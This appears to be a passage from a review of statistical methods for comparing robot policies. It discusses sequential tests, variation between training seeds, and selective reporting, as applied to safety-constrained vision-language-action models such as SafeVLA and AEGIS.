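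Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, warn that running a few more episodes and testing again when a result is almost significant is a form of p-hacking, because every extra look at the data is another opportunity for a significant result to occur by chance. Their sequential test, STEP, divides the permitted 5% error among all the looks up to a preset maximum. On a real robot, it detected an improvement in success rate from 56% to 92% after about 20 attempts per policy. It reached no decision on two policies that succeeded in 68% and 76% of 100 attempts each.

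Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extend sequential testing to scores that give partial credit. Their evidence measure X starts at 1, and after each pair of attempts the test updates it by

X ← X × [1 + ξ(r_new − r_old)]

where r_new and r_old are the two policies' scores between 0 and 1, and ξ sets how strongly each pair counts. With ξ = 0.2, an attempt that only the new policy completes raises X by 20%, and one that only the old policy completes lowers it by 20%. The test declares the new policy better once X reaches 1/0.05 = 20, which at this setting takes at least 17 wins. Partial credit reduced the number of simulated attempts by about 70% compared with a fixed-size test. It could help determine sooner whether a constrained robot makes more progress, but a robot can make more progress without finishing more tasks.

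### One training run per method

A number called the seed determines the random choices made during training, such as which actions the robot tries. Two runs with the same settings but different seeds produce different policies. A run's test episodes measure only the policy that run produced. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) states that a confidence interval over one policy's attempts doesn't describe the variation between seeds.

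If success varies between runs with a standard deviation of σ, and each method has only one run, the full standard error is

SE_total = √(SE² + 2σ²)

Zhang and colleagues report no repeated training runs and no error bars on success, so it is unknown how much the success rates of SafeVLA and FLaRe vary between training runs. Other robot studies suggest that this variation can matter. *HIVE-Bench* (2026) trained four policies three times each on simulated kitchen tasks and found standard deviations between 0.18 and 1.74 percentage points. The most variable policy's success rate ranged from 28.2% to 32.3%, although the four policies ranked in the same order every time.

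If the average success rates of SafeVLA and FLaRe each had a standard deviation of 1.7 points between training runs, the standard error of the gain would rise from 2.3 to 3.4 points, and its 95% interval would widen to between −3.5 and 9.6 points. More test episodes could not bring the standard error below 2.4 points, the amount due to variation between runs. Detecting a 3-point gain with 80% power would take at least six training runs of each method, even with unlimited testing.

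The variation can be much larger on a real robot. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) tested four versions of the VLA SmolVLA that differed only in their seed. In ten attempts each, the arm started moving 2, 3, 6 and 10 times, although the four versions were about equally good at predicting actions in demonstrations held out of training. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) found almost no difference between two seeds of π0.5, which succeeded in 98 of 150 and 32 of 50 attempts. These policies learned by imitation, so their variation is only a rough guide to what to expect from constrained fine-tuning. Tayal and Nambi did repeat ShieldVLA's training, and its safe success varied by 3 to 5 percentage points over three runs, but testing each run on 200 episodes would by itself cause variation of about 3.5 points.

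### SafeVLA with other Lagrangian algorithms

The closest thing to repeated runs in the SafeVLA study is the comparison of three rules for adjusting the Lagrange multiplier:

| Training | Navigation | Pick-up | Fetching | Average success | Average violations per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA, standard rule | 86.5% | 92.8% | 63.7% | 81.0% | 3.4 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 84.9% | 92.8% | 67.3% | 81.7% | 4.3 |
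| PID Lagrangian | 85.9% | 86.2% | 63.5% | 78.5% | 4.1 |
| FLaRe | 82.2% | 91.2% | 60.5% | 78.0% | 20.9 |

SafeVLA's average of 3.4 violations is based on the paper's main results, which list 8.08 violations on fetching. The paper's test of visual changes lists 8.98 for the same houses without those changes, but only 8.08 matches the reported 83.58% reduction.

The average success rates of the three constrained versions have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. The limited number of test episodes alone gives each average a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the differences between the versions could be entirely due to chance. The PID version scored 5 points lower than FLaRe on pick-up, but even that difference is only 1.5 standard errors from zero.

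Together, the three versions' results favor the constraint somewhat more than SafeVLA's result alone does. The versions beat FLaRe in eight of nine comparisons, by an average of 2.4 points. But all three are compared with the same FLaRe scores, so an unlucky training run or test for FLaRe would make every constrained version look better than it should.

### Larger effects on violations and with AEGIS

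The reduction in violations is much harder to attribute to chance. The three constrained versions averaged 79% to 84% fewer violations than FLaRe, and each had fewer on every task.

Zhang and colleagues don't report how much the number of violations varied between episodes, but their other figures set an upper limit. On navigation, FLaRe averaged 12.36 violations, and its worst episode had at most about 350. The variation would be greatest if every episode had either 0 or 350 violations, which gives a standard deviation of 65. Even then, the drop from 12.36 to 1.85 violations would be about 2.3 standard errors from zero. Any more plausible distribution would have a smaller standard deviation, so the evidence would be stronger.

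AEGIS's gain in success is also too large for chance variation between episodes to explain. Hu and colleagues measured a rise from 57.8% to 67.5% over 1,600 episodes, which is 5.7 standard errors from zero and has a 95% interval of 6.4 to 13.0 points. Variation between training runs can't explain the difference either, because the policy's weights were the same with and without the filter.

That interval shows how much the result would be expected to vary if Hu and colleagues tested the same 32 scenarios again with new object positions. The average gain was below this interval in both repeat tests by other researchers, which suggests that details of the setup matter too. New kinds of task add more uncertainty. Success changed by +9.2, +22.8, +15.0 and −8.0 points across the four groups of tasks, and the loss on the long tasks is 2.3 standard errors from zero. If these groups were a random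 sample of everything a robot might do, the average gain would be only 1.5 standard errors from zero.

More episodes in the same scenarios wouldn't reduce this uncertainty. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) separates the randomness of individual attempts from differences in difficulty between scenes. Repeating an attempt in the same scene averages out only that randomness. *Physical AI* similarly advises that testing more sites or conditions can be more useful than adding training seeds when the sites differ greatly.

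### Selective reporting

Standard errors are also reliable only if researchers would have published the result whichever way it came out. Jiang and colleagues observe that robotics researchers choose which benchmarks to report and tune their methods to do well on them, so new papers almost always claim the best result on every benchmark they include. If several safety methods had no effect on success, but only those that showed a gain by chance were reported in abstracts, the published gains would look like evidence that safety constraints raise success.

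The SafeVLA study shows little sign of selective reporting. It includes the weak PID result and all eight comparisons with other base policies on ProcTHOR and RoboTHOR, four of which showed a fall in success. Reporting only the four increases would have made the average gain appear to be 4.0 points instead of 1.3.
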